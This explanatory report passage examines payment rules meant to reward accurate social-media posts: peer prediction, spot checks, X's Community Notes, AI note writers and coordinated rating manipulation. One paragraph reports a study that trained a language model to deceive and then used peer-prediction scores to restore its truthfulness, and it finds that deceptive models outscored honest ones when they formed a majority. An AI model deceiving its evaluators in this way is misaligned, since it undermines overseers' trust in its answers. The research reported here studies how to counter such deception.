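The incentive also shrinks when false posts are rare. If 95% of posts are true, honest judges agree on the same post 68% of the time, but their judgments of different posts now match 65% of the time, so honesty earns only 0.034 points. The platform would have to pay $58 per point. It can avoid this by giving judges a selection in which roughly half the posts are doubtful.

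The judges must not know which posts count towards which part of the payment, and the posts must look alike beforehand, or judges could coordinate on the shared ones. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), two judges and two posts can be enough if the platform knows which answers tend to occur together. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) examines how many posts it takes when the platform does not know this, which researchers are still working out.

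### Verdicts that come in degrees

Fact-checkers often use more than two ratings, such as "false", "mostly false", "mostly true" and "true". The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule doesn't work with these scales. A judge who thinks a post is "mostly true" expects many others to say "true", so the judges can all earn more by rating both "mostly true" and "true" posts as "true".

Shnayder and colleagues checked how common the problem is, using 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other's work. Paying for exact agreement was safe on only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and on none with more than three.

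Their solution, the correlated agreement rule, changes what counts as agreement. For every pair of answers i and j, the platform calculates:

Δ(i, j) = P(one judge says i and the other says j on the same post) − P(i) × P(j)

If Δ is positive, the pair of answers turns up on the same post more often than by chance, and the rule treats it as a match. "True" and "mostly true" would then match, so nobody gains by merging them. In the example with two answers, Δ is 0.09 for each matching pair, which adds up to the 0.18 in the table.

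Shnayder and colleagues prove that no joint strategy pays more than honesty under this rule, and that a judge who ignores the posts earns zero. The platform can estimate the signs of Δ from the judges' own answers. It splits the posts into two halves and scores each half using the signs estimated from the other, so judges' answers can't influence the rule that scores them. The number of posts this takes grows with the cube of the number of possible ratings, which is a good reason to keep the rating scale short.

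Under this rule, if "mostly true" and "true" occur with exactly the same pattern of answers from other judges, a judge earns as much by reporting one as the other, and the rating stops distinguishing between them.

Judges' impressions vary by degree even when the form offers only two answers. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that this undermines payment rules proved truthful for yes/no impressions. In its example, each judge's impression falls on a continuous scale with an average of zero and combines the item's actual quality and the judge's personal error in equal measure. Judges receive 1 if they agree and 0 if they disagree.

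Suppose the platform tells judges to say "true" if their impression is above 0.1. A judge whose impression is 0.11 should say "true", but the other judge's impression is usually closer to the average. The first judge therefore sees only a 48% chance that it is above 0.1, and is more likely to match by saying "false". Once judges just above 0.1 switch, the effective cutoff rises to perhaps 0.13, and those just above 0.13 have the same reason to switch. This continues until everyone says "false" about everything.

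The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule avoids this collapse, but the platform still can't choose where the line goes. With the same numbers, the line settles at zero, so judges call half of the posts false even if the platform tells them to say "false" only when they are nearly certain. Frongillo and colleagues find similar limits in correlated agreement and in a small-group version of Prelec's rule. They suggest asking for finer ratings, such as low, medium and high, which the platform then converts into two categories. This gives the platform more lines to choose from, though not complete freedom.

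### When both judges ask the same AI

The last row of the earlier table shows the most serious problem for anyone designing such a rule now. Two judges who paste the same AI verdict agree on every shared post but on only half of the unrelated ones, so they score 0.50 points without reading anything, nearly three times as much as honest judges. The AI's accuracy doesn't affect this score. At $11.11 per point, they get $5.56 a post, while honest judges get $2, which only covers the $2 of time they spend.

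Judges can get paid without reading the posts, and they don't need to coordinate to do it. Suppose everyone else is honest and one judge starts using an AI whose mistakes are unrelated to people's. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the judge earns 0.06 points, or $0.67, a post for no work. The platform can make reading worthwhile again by raising the rate to $16.67 per point. But if the AI is right 80% of the time, pasting its answers earns as much as reading does, and no rate is high enough to cover the effort of reading.

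*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) considers students grading each other's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its length and count the spelling mistakes. If a group bases its grades on length, the grades will agree very well, and a payment rule that uses only the grades can't distinguish this from agreement based on careful reading. The paper proves that for any such rule that works without advance knowledge of the answers, there are situations in which everyone prefers to coordinate on the easy clue.

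Shnayder and colleagues accept the point, but say their rule still works if the positive Δ values add up to more for careful judging than for any easy clue, such as the colour of an image's top-left pixel. Easy clues used to be fairly poor, but an AI verdict takes almost no effort and is specific to the post. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, cite a finding that up to 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used language models to cheat when summarising texts.

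### Paying only for what an AI wouldn't have said

Zhang and colleagues fix the correlated agreement rule by having the platform ask an AI about the same posts. The bonus is as before, but for the penalty the platform compares answers to two different posts on which its AI gave the same verdict. Two judges who paste the AI's verdict now agree on both the shared post and the comparison posts, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest judges still earn something, because they sometimes agree with each other where the AI is wrong.

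How much honest judges earn depends on how often the AI is wrong. The amounts below use the section's numbers and assume that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to people's.

| The AI is right | Average payment for honest judging | Rate needed to cover $2 of work |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 0.173 | $12 per point |
| 80% | 0.115 | $17 |
| 95% | 0.034 | $58 |
| 99% | 0.007 | $281 |

The repair also depends on using the same AI model as the judges. If the judges share a different model that is right 80% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes, pasting its answers earns 0.44, while judging honestly earns 0.115. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the gap would be smaller. Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each model that judges might be using and keeping the lowest.

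Two proven results rest on different assumptions. Stopping every kind of cheating requires the platform's AI answers to account for nearly all of the connection between different cheats' AI answers, and between those answers and the truth. Stopping simple cheating, in which people copy an AI or guess on some posts and answer honestly on the rest, only requires that people's answers remain more closely related to each other than AI answers are to people's answers or to other AI answers.

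They tested both assumptions on two sets of real ratings. In one, five workers had labelled each of 3,459 social media comments on political news for hateful, offensive or toxic content. In the other, four people had rated each of 10,461 comparisons between pairs of AI answers. Five language models, including GPT-4, rated the same items. The stronger assumption failed, since answers from the same model stayed related even after allowing for another answer from that model. The weaker one generally held when the platform and the cheats used the same model.

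Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of the workers with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some guessed, and others gave the most common label 90% of the time. The next table shows how well each method separated the remaining workers from the cheats. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Ratings | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement | Correlated agreement, allowing for AI |
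|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Preferred AI answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

On the comments, the repaired rule did little better than ordinary correlated agreement. Its advantage was larger on the preference ratings, especially when the mix of cheats was unfavourable. In the worst tenth of trials on those ratings, correlated agreement scored 0.43 or less, so it ranked cheats above honest workers. The corresponding cutoff for the repaired rule was 0.77. In most cases, the repaired rule beat the ordinary one even when the platform had AI answers for only half the items.

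These results are encouraging for spotting lazy raters, but they don't show that the rule would make anyone work harder, because nobody was paid under it. The tasks also suited people, since whether a comment is offensive is partly a matter of human opinion, unlike whether a claim about waiting lists is true. Current AI models are also far stronger than the five tested. Zhang and colleagues warn that if AI becomes much better than people at a task, their method could reward people for sharing the same mistake.

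### Do people answer honestly?

Experiments on whether people behave as the theory predicts have given mixed results. Gao and colleagues list three studies, from 2011, 2012 and 2014, in which participants answered truthfully. In another 2014 study, which Gao ran with different co-authors, participants settled on answers that carried no information. Shnayder and colleagues find this last result compelling. They note that the 2014 study with truthful answers offered participants many possible responses, which makes it harder to coordinate on an uninformative one. A platform that asks judges "true or false?" offers only two responses, which makes coordination easiest.

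Experiments on AI models are larger, and Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, describe an extensive series. Several models answer a question, and a separate "expert" model predicts one model's answer, both with and without seeing another's. The model whose answer helped gets the improvement as its score:

score = log P(B's answer, given A's answer) − log P(B's answer)

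The expert doesn't need to know the right answer. In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to deceive. They then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, using these scores to mark the better one in each pair. This recovered most of the truthfulness it had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well.

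Small experts were often better at catching deception. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror. A capable juror can work out most of the case alone, but a weak one must rely on the witness, so an honest witness helps a lot and a lying one does obvious damage.

Two other findings matter more for social media. With four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone liar scored lower than the honest models, but liars scored higher when they made up half the group or more. A much smaller expert worked better against liars, and even with three liars each model would usually have gained by switching to honesty. The method also worked best where answers follow from reasoning. The correlation between a model's score and its accuracy was 0.80 across mathematical topics and 0.02 for the humanities. For general knowledge, which includes most claims in the news, it was −0.56,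 so less accurate models tended to score higher.

### Spot checks may do better alone

If a trusted reviewer can check some of the posts, payment doesn't have to depend on agreement between judges alone, because judges can be compared with the reviewer on those posts. For unchecked posts, Gao and colleagues argue that it is better to pay a flat fee than to compare judges with each other.

Their reasoning starts with a single judge who can read a post or copy an AI. If the flat fee is the same either way, only the spot checks matter. The judge reads when:

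chance of a check × (extra pay from reading, if checked) ≥ cost of reading

Suppose a reviewer who is always right checks some of the posts. For each checked post, the platform pays a judge $50 for matching the reviewer's answer, minus $50 if the judge's answer matches the reviewer's on a different post. A judge who reads the post matches the first answer 80% of the time and the second 50% of the time, and so earns $15 on average. Copying an AI that is right 60% of the time earns $5 on average. Reading therefore earns $10 more per checked post. Because it costs the judge $2 per post, the platform has to check at least 20% of posts to make reading worthwhile, whatever the other judges do.

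Suppose the platform replaces the flat fee with peer prediction at $11.11 per point, and every judge habitually pastes the same AI verdict. A judge who starts reading earns less on the unchecked posts, because their verdicts no longer match the others'. The spot checks have to make up for this loss as well as for the effort of reading. They now need to cover 46% of posts before a lone judge would break the habit, and 41% before a group of honest judges would earn more than a group of copiers. Gao and colleagues prove that the flat fee needs no more checks than a mixture of peer prediction and spot checks, for every peer prediction rule they knew of except those that need advance knowledge or a very large crowd.

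If the AI is right 80% of the time, spot checks can't give judges a reason to read either. But the platform loses no accuracy, because the copied verdicts are as accurate as the judges' own. Agreement pay lacks this safeguard because it pays the same for copying a bad AI as for copying a good one.

Two of the three authors had already tried the simple system with students and reported that it worked over three years of a large class. A related design by Luca de Alfaro and others arranges students in a tree. Trusted graders check the students at the top, whose answers then determine the rewards of the students below them, and so on down the tree. If the students at the top have a strong enough reason to be honest, honesty is the only equilibrium at every level, so a few checks could cover many judges. The design requires everyone to know which level they are on.

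*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defends peer prediction by estimating the share of tasks a platform would have to spot-check to motivate judges equally well. In the paper's simulation, 50 judges rated 50 items each and could put in any amount of effort, and the platform paid them according to their rank. When the platform aimed for a moderately high level of effort, several peer prediction rules did nearly as well as checking half the items, and two simple ones did better than checking 60%.

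The disagreement comes mostly from what each side assumes about the judges. Xu and colleagues assume that judges report what they see, and ask how much effort each will make when the others make a similar effort. Gao and colleagues ask what happens when all the judges could slack off together. Before cheap AI, it was hard for judges to coordinate on a useless clue, so Xu and colleagues' assumption was reasonable for many tasks. It is hard to defend when every judge can consult the same chatbot.

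### What it would take to use this for creators

A platform can't apply these rules directly to creators' posts, because the rules need two people to answer the same question, chosen by somebody else. Creators choose their own subjects, so paying them for matching each other would reward anyone who repeated a story that others were already posting. Someone with two accounts could post the same made-up story on both and be paid for the agreement.

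Creators and judges need separate roles. The platform would pick the posts, assign them to judges at random, hide the author's name where possible and keep the judges' answers secret until all of them had answered. The judges' verdicts would determine whether the creator received a bonus or lost some of the reserve.

Even so, some judges would have a stake in the result. Shnayder and colleagues assume that judges care only about their payment, and note that this leaves out people such as a restaurant reviewer who wants to drive customers to the restaurant. A judge who thinks a post is false and calls it true expects to lose 0.36 points, which is $4 at $11.11 per point. A fabricator with $25 of pay and a $225 reserve at risk could easily afford to pay the judge that much. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) studies a similar trade among scientists, who find strangers online willing to exchange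 favourable reviews. It reports that writing a favourable review that would convince the other reviewers used to be the hard part, and that language models have made this easy.

Paying five judges $2 each costs $10 a post, as much as the half-hour audit described earlier. If each judge is right 80% of the time and they make independent mistakes, their majority is right 94% of the time, about as good as the reviewer who wrongly failed 5% of accurate posts. The case for peer prediction therefore rests on claims that a reviewer can't settle from records, but those are the claims for which 80% accuracy and independent mistakes are least plausible.

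The rule fails when judges share a false belief. Suppose 80% of judges believe a myth about the minister. A judge who knows it is false, and knows how many others believe it, expects to earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for calling it true and −0.3 for calling it false. Because the rule uses only the judges' reports, it pays this judge to call the myth true.

Prelec's rule can do better here. Suppose the claim is a myth that 70% of judges believe, and they predict that 90% will agree with them. The other 30% know it is false and predict that 70% will call it true. "False" is then much more common than the judges predicted and scores 0.77, while "true" scores −0.18. But the scores would be the same if the 70% were right and the 30% were conspiracy theorists who knew they were a minority. The rule favours whoever better predicts what other people think, and on a political question that ability may have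 little to do with the evidence.

Creators can also exploit errors that judges share. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) studies a similar problem in soil measurement, where landowners paid in credits for storing carbon could change the soil's moisture to mislead the sensors. It proves that payment rules of the kind it studies can deter such manipulation only if the sensors respond to it differently. If it misleads them all in the same way, it looks the same as a real increase in carbon. In tests on 37,280 European soil samples, simple ways of combining the readings gave up to 57% too much credit. A method that used the differences between sensors was about seven times less sensitive to moisture, but it was less precise when nobody was cheating. Similarly, if a creator learns which phrases or images persuade judges, adding more judges with the same habits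 wouldn't help.

Using varied judges also makes partisan voting less profitable. Suppose every judge calls a post true whenever it favours their own party. Two judges from the same party then earn 0.5, like two who share an AI, while two from opposite parties earn −0.5 because they never agree. With random pairing and equal numbers on each side, partisan judges average zero and honest ones earn 0.18. Pairing each judge only with someone from the other party would make partisan voting lose money every time, although the judges could still earn 0.5 by all following one party's line.

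## Get a verdict from raters who usually disagree

X's Community Notes system also depends on agreement between opposing sides, but raters don't have to declare a party. Volunteers write corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections, and X infers each rater's side from their past ratings. Researchers call the method a bridging algorithm because it approves a correction only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. An approved correction, or displayed note, appears publicly under the post. Meta and TikTok use the same core algorithm. A platform that wants to pay for accuracy could use these verdicts on claims that no record settles, such as the one about hospital waiting lists.

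### From a draft to a displayed note

Contributors need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, a study of the system's first four years. A note then goes through four steps:

1. A contributor writes a short explanation of why a post is misleading, usually with a link to a source.
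2. Other contributors rate the note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful" and tick their reasons, such as good sources or biased language.
3. The algorithm gives the note one of three statuses: helpful, not helpful, or needs more ratings. X displays only the helpful ones.
4. The status can change as more ratings come in. After two weeks X usually locks it.

New contributors can only rate notes. They gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status, lose points when they don't, and can write notes once they have five points. Nobody earns money, but newcomers who want to write have a reason to guess what other raters will decide, just as they would if paid a bonus for siding with the majority.

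### How the algorithm discounts partisan support

The algorithm treats each rating as a sum of four parts:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X's basic rule is to display a note if its helpfulness score is above 0.40 and its viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Viewpoint scores are positive for one side and negative for the other.

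Suppose the overall mean is 0.2 and there are two raters of average leniency (zero), with viewpoints of +1 and −1.

| | Partisan note | Note with broad support |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Viewpoint | 0.6 | 0 |
| Predicted rating from the +1 rater | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Predicted rating from the −1 rater | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

The −0.3 is lower than any rating a person can give, and means a firm "not helpful". If nine raters in ten came from the +1 side, the partisan note would average 0.78, higher than the other note's 0.70. A majority vote would wrongly pick the partisan note, while the bridging algorithm attributes that note's popularity to its viewpoint.

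X can observe only the ratings, so an algorithm looks for the leniency, helpfulness and viewpoint values that best predict them. It penalises large values, more heavily for helpfulness than for viewpoint. When either could explain a note's support, the algorithm therefore favours viewpoint. *Birdwatch* (2022), the paper that introduced the method under the system's original name, presents this as deliberate caution.

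The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Suppose it has the same effect as adding two ratings of zero. A note whose real helpfulness is 0.5 would then get an estimate of 0.5 × n / (n + 2) after n ratings, which is 0.36 after five and 0.42 after ten. These numbers are illustrative, but *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the X staff who run the system, puts the effective minimum for display at ten ratings.

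The formula has no term for whether a note is true. If one side rejects a correct note about waiting lists, the note gets the same scores as a partisan one and stays hidden. After adjusting for viewpoint, the model also gives careful and careless raters equal influence. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) proposes weighting raters by quality instead.

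### How often a displayed note is right

Displayed notes are mostly accurate where researchers have checked them. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines, which found that 97% were entirely accurate. Note writers can link to a large official literature on vaccines, so notes on a minister's reforms may be less accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites research in which small, diverse groups identified misinformation with about the same precision as professional fact-checkers.

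An accurate note isn't enough for a payment rule, because a note can add correct context to a post that is basically true. *Fact-check?* (2026) has the most useful figures on this. It sorts 19,042 posts that people had asked about on X by whether Grok, X's chatbot, judged them true or false.

| Grok's verdict on the post | Somebody wrote a note against it | X displayed such a note |
|---|---|---|
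| True | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| False | 25.4% | 7.0% |

The last column is the share of posts with a note multiplied by the share of those posts that displayed one. Of the displayed notes on posts Grok classified as true, 37.4% addressed framing, context, old information or side details without disputing the main claim.

If half of all posts were false, a displayed note would raise the probability that a post was false from 50% to 82%, while the lack of a note would lower it only to 49%. A $20 bonus for every post without a displayed note would therefore be worth $19.69 to the accurate writer in the running example and $18.60 to the fabricator, so it would barely favour accuracy.

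Taking money from creators whenever a note appears works better, but it costs honest creators a lot. If 7% of fabricated posts are caught, the platform must take $331 on top of cancelling the payment to make fabrication unprofitable. A careful writer would lose both, $356 in all, on each of the 1.6% of their posts that get a note. That averages about $5.50 across all their posts, compared with $1.25 under the random audits described earlier. Counting only notes that dispute the main claim would cut the average to about $3.50, as long as it didn't also let more fabricated posts through.

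Grok is a questionable benchmark, though. It makes mistakes, and X's own AI note writer uses Grok models, so some of the agreement between notes and Grok's verdicts may come from the same model producing both.

### Most notes never get a verdict

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors to X's Community Notes had written 1.85 million notes by January 2025. Raters had approved 7.9% of them and rejected 4.0%, and the other 88.1% still needed more ratings. *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025) cites a separate count by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, in which the share of English notes X displayed fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025. Meta displays about 6% of its notes.

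Newer figures are a little better. Contributors wrote 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, and X displayed 9.6% of them, based on counts in the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes X displays each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, after X allowed AI writers.

Lack of ratings only partly explains why notes stay undecided, since 46% of undecided notes have at least ten. Another reason is a filter that stops a note if its early ratings split sharply along partisan lines. The R Street Institute points out that most of those ratings may have been positive.

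Small posts are the least likely to get a verdict, because few contributors see them. X offers AI writers lists of posts that users have questioned. Even the longest list contains only about 24,000 posts a day, which draw 8.1% of all post views. During four weeks in June 2026, X's own AI writer submitted notes on 8,981 of the 682,889 posts in that list, and raters approved notes on 946. Someone who spreads 300 fabricated posts over many accounts, with a few thousand views each, therefore faces little risk of a verdict under this system.

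The pattern suits a payment rule better for large posts. Mohammadi and colleagues recount that contributors prefer to correct influential accounts with many followers, whereas professional fact-checkers more often choose less influential ones. The earlier arithmetic supported concentrating checks on the posts that earn the most, and volunteers already do something similar.

### Too late for readers, but in time for payday

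Displayed notes have appeared an average of 26 hours after the post, while a post on X gets half its reposts in about six hours. One study that Mohammadi and colleagues review found a shorter delay of 15 hours, but by then a post had typically reached 80% of its audience.

The average time to a verdict is longer than the typical time because a few notes take very long. In the R Street Institute's data, the median time from writing a note to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, but the slowest tenth took about 45 hours or more. These figures exclude the time before someone writes a note and the notes that never get a verdict. X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025 after public criticism that Community Notes was slow, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

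Such delays matter much less for pay. A note that arrives after two days is too late for most readers, but X pays creators every two weeks, so the note is usually early enough to stop the payment. Posts from the end of a payment period and notes whose status changes later are harder to handle. The platform can cover both by holding the money for each post until two weeks after the note's creation, when the status locks. The writer who finishes four accurate posts a day would then have to finance about another $1,600 of work.

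### Which subjects, languages and authors get notes

The bridging rule is hardest to satisfy on the subjects where people most want a verdict. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found that 74% of accurate notes on misinformation about the 2024 US election never reached the public. In the R Street Institute's data, X displayed 5.7% of human-written notes about politics. A creator who fabricates stories about politicians therefore runs less risk of a penalty than one who invents celebrity deaths, so a payment rule with the same penalty for both would push fabricators towards politics.

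Success also varies by language. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, studied 671,358 notes written between September 2024 and June 2025 and found that the programme had caught on in some language communities and failed in others. X uses separate versions of the algorithm for newer countries and for communities outside English, so that notes with fewer raters can still win approval. Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, lists six languages, but Meta so far publishes notes only in the United States and is testing them in 16 Latin American countries. If nobody writes notes in a creator's language, q is zero and no penalty will deter that creator.

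The algorithm also doesn't correct for who writes the notes. It balances the two sides when they rate a note, but contributors choose which posts to write about, and research shows that they judge posts by political opponents more harshly. One study found that posts by Republicans were more likely to get notes than posts by Democrats. Republicans may have posted more misleading claims, more contributors may have been looking for them, or both, and we can't tell which from the number of notes. If pay depended on notes, a creator with many hostile contributors would be more likely to lose pay for the same mistakes.

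Volunteers who write notes also depend on professional fact-checkers. Stewart and colleagues cite a finding that at least 5% of English notes, and 7% of displayed ones, link to a professional fact-checker. Another report found that 8.3% of all notes were displayed, compared with 12% of those citing a professional fact-check. In Stewart and colleagues' own data, raters also prefer notes with these links, although few notes have them. Meta has ended its US contracts with fact-checkers, and 73.3% of the organisations certified by the International Fact-Checking Network received money from Meta. Platforms that replace fact-checkers with notes may therefore be cutting off funding for some of the best sources that notes use.

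### What raters did when the rule changed

Until 28 February 2022, X displayed notes that a high enough proportion of raters found helpful. It then replaced this majority rule with the bridging algorithm and told contributors about the change in a banner. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors.

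Before the change, contributors' estimated viewpoints formed two separate groups. The groups gradually became less distinct afterwards. A measure of how neatly contributors split into opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, while the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%, so contributors disagreed more often but less along group lines. The results were similar for contributors who took part in both periods, so newcomers probably didn't cause the whole shift.

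Bertani and colleagues offer an explanation for the extra negativity. New contributors must cast ratings that match the final verdict to earn the right to write notes. Finding an obvious flaw in a note takes less effort than confirming that its sources support it, so the easiest way for a newcomer to collect points is to vote "not helpful".

The evidence that the notes themselves improved is weak. Ten independent people judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.155). The algorithm's estimates of helpfulness didn't change significantly. The algorithm also gave a verdict on a smaller share of notes than majority rule did, which Bertani and colleagues describe as trading coverage for broader agreement. X was growing and changing in other ways during these months, so the comparison can't prove that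 the algorithm caused the shift. It does suggest that volunteers adjust to what a system rewards, which is a reason to expect them to adjust again if money is involved.

### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers connect AI systems that write notes, while people still do all the rating. In the R Street Institute's seven months of data, X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. AI notes did better in every main subject, including politics, where X displayed 15.8% of them.

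Those comparisons don't hold the posts constant. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, came closer by comparing 1,614 notes from an AI writer they built with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. People rated the AI notes higher. The advantage was about ten percentage points among politically neutral raters and similar on the left, but only about one point on the right. It was also small or absent on posts about AI-generated content, where a platform worried about fabricated posts most needs help.

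X displayed 13% of Li and Bakker's AI notes and 18% of the human notes. At the time, an AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so most human notes were submitted earlier and received more than twice as many ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a higher helpfulness score, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

The most common complaint about AI notes is that they weren't needed, which was the reason for about half of the "not helpful" ratings. The R Street Institute describes a note that correctly traced a meme character's origin but missed that the post was a joke. Under a payment rule, a creator could lose money over this kind of mistake, even though a reader would never have taken the joke for a factual claim.

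Combining AI and people has worked less well so far. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises after suggestions from contributors. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that revision made the notes more helpful, but X displayed only 1.8% of them, compared with 14.1% of AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. Half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters. However, 76.5% of the posts they were written for had no other note.

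X's own AI writer now produces 52% of all displayed notes. It reaches that share by predicting which posts raters will want a note on, discarding weak drafts and deleting notes that get poor early ratings. X trained its special version of Grok on what raters had found helpful. This is a sensible way to get notes approved, and it will often favor accurate notes, but it does not train for accuracy directly.

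Notes already depended on a few writers in 2024, when the top 1% of authors wrote almost a third of the helpful ones, according to Indicator, a news site that covers online deception. But tying pay to notes would create a new conflict of interest for X, because its own software would write most of the accusations and X would keep the money when raters agreed. Miller and colleagues stress that the software uses only the tools available to other developers, that its code is public, and that raters have the final say.

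The raters' independence is harder to guarantee. Raters on both sides could ask the same chatbot about a note, much as peer judges might paste the same AI verdict, and the algorithm would count their matching ratings as agreement between people with opposing views.

### Biased raters and organised ones

Truong and colleagues tested X's published code on simulated data, which let them compare its decisions with each note's true helpfulness. When every simulated rater rated every note, the algorithm displayed all but 1.3% of the helpful notes. With ratings as scarce as they are in reality, it left out more than 40% of the helpful notes under every condition, even though all the raters were honest. That figure exceeded 80% when raters varied a lot in leniency. When the notes were highly partisan, almost 80% of those displayed were unhelpful.

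Both kinds of error fell when raters chose to rate notes from the other side. Platforms could use this by assigning notes to raters instead of letting them pick, as with the peer judges in the previous section.

Dishonest raters did more damage. X removes people whose ratings keep departing from the final verdicts, and in the simulation this worked while dishonest raters were rare. Once about 12% of raters consistently voted down notes they knew were helpful, even without coordinating, they shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer caught them and no helpful notes got through.

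These simulations cover the core algorithm but not every defence that X has added, so they show where the method is weak but not how often it fails in practice. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, used real data from X and found that a coordinated group could push up to 10.7% of the lower-quality notes over the display threshold with fewer than ten ratings. X has since added defences against this.

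Organised voting already happens without any money at stake. The *Columbia Journalism Review* describes an account called Shadow of Ezra, which made an unsupported claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and drugs. A note refuting the claim won approval within about three hours. The account then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and a day later the note had lost that approval. Researchers found at least twenty other similar appeals from that account and another channel.

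### What money does to the verdict

In the running example, a displayed note would cost the creator of a fabricated post the $25 payment and the $225 reserve, so keeping it hidden is worth $250. For a post that had earned $2,500, it would be worth $2,725. The threat of suspension would make it worth even more. Raters are even cheaper to bribe than peer judges, because they are volunteers who are paid nothing for an honest rating, which the R Street Institute estimates takes a minute and a half.

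Someone who can get a false note displayed could also threaten an honest creator, who would have the same $250 to lose. Rivals have less reason to do this for money. If 100 equal posts share $2,500, cancelling the payment for one adds only 25 cents to each of the others. Political opponents, though, could take away people's pay as well as contradict them. Meta avoids the problem by attaching no penalty to notes. It also lets authors request another review by different contributors, and it takes the note down if those reviewers agree it isn't helpful.

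A platform can reduce the reward for gaming by using notes to choose which posts reviewers audit. The table applies the rates from *Fact-check?* to the running example, again assuming that a review costs $10 and that reviewers wrongly fail 5% of accurate posts.

| What triggers the loss | Fabricated posts caught | Loss needed on top of the cancelled payment | Average loss on an accurate post | Review cost per accurate post |
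|---|---|---|---|---|
| A displayed note | 7% | $331 | $5.50 | $0 |
| A displayed note, confirmed by a reviewer | 7% | $331 | $0.28 | $0.16 |
| Any note against the post, confirmed by a reviewer | 25% | $73 | $0.49 | $1.00 |

The option in the last row does best. Compared with auditing a random tenth of posts, it catches more than three times as many fabricated posts, needs a much smaller penalty and costs no more per accurate post. Voting a note down would no longer help a fabricator, because the audit would start when somebody wrote the note. The new weakness is that people could harass a creator with pointless notes and waste reviewers' time. A platform could limit audit requests by each writer's record, as X already does with notes from AI writers. X scores an AI writer by its approvals minus its rejections, as a share of its notes, and allows 50 notes a day at a score of 10% and 500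 at 20%.

The 25% comes from posts that someone was already suspicious enough to ask about, so ordinary posts would attract fewer notes. Some random audits would still be needed, particularly for small posts and languages with few contributors.

A reviewer can't confirm every note either. For the claim that the minister's reforms lengthened waiting lists, the raters' agreement may be the best verdict available. In such cases, the platform could cancel the payment for the post and leave the reserve alone. At a 1.6% rate of mistaken notes, this would cost a careful writer about 39 cents a post on average, and a creator would have only $25 to gain by rigging the vote.

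## Tie pay to published corrections, as X and Weibo have done

X cancels the payment for a corrected post but leaves the creator's other earnings alone. Weibo, a similar Chinese platform, can also cancel payment for a corrected post, and it pays the people who write corrections. Researchers have measured how corrections affect posts and their authors on X, and how paying correction writers changed the supply of corrections on Weibo.

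### X stops paying for corrected posts

On 29 October 2023 Elon Musk announced that posts corrected by Community Notes would no longer earn a share of revenue. He wrote that the aim was to "maximize the incentive for accuracy over sensationalism". Hetzner (2023) reports in *Elon Musk threatens to demonetize X creators who spread verifiable falsehoods* that the announcement came soon after the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether X was meeting its legal duties on disinformation.

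Musk also said that any attempt to use notes against creators people disliked would be "immediately obvious" because X had published its code. Outsiders can download the notes and look for organised voting, but the creator may already have lost a payment by the time they find it.

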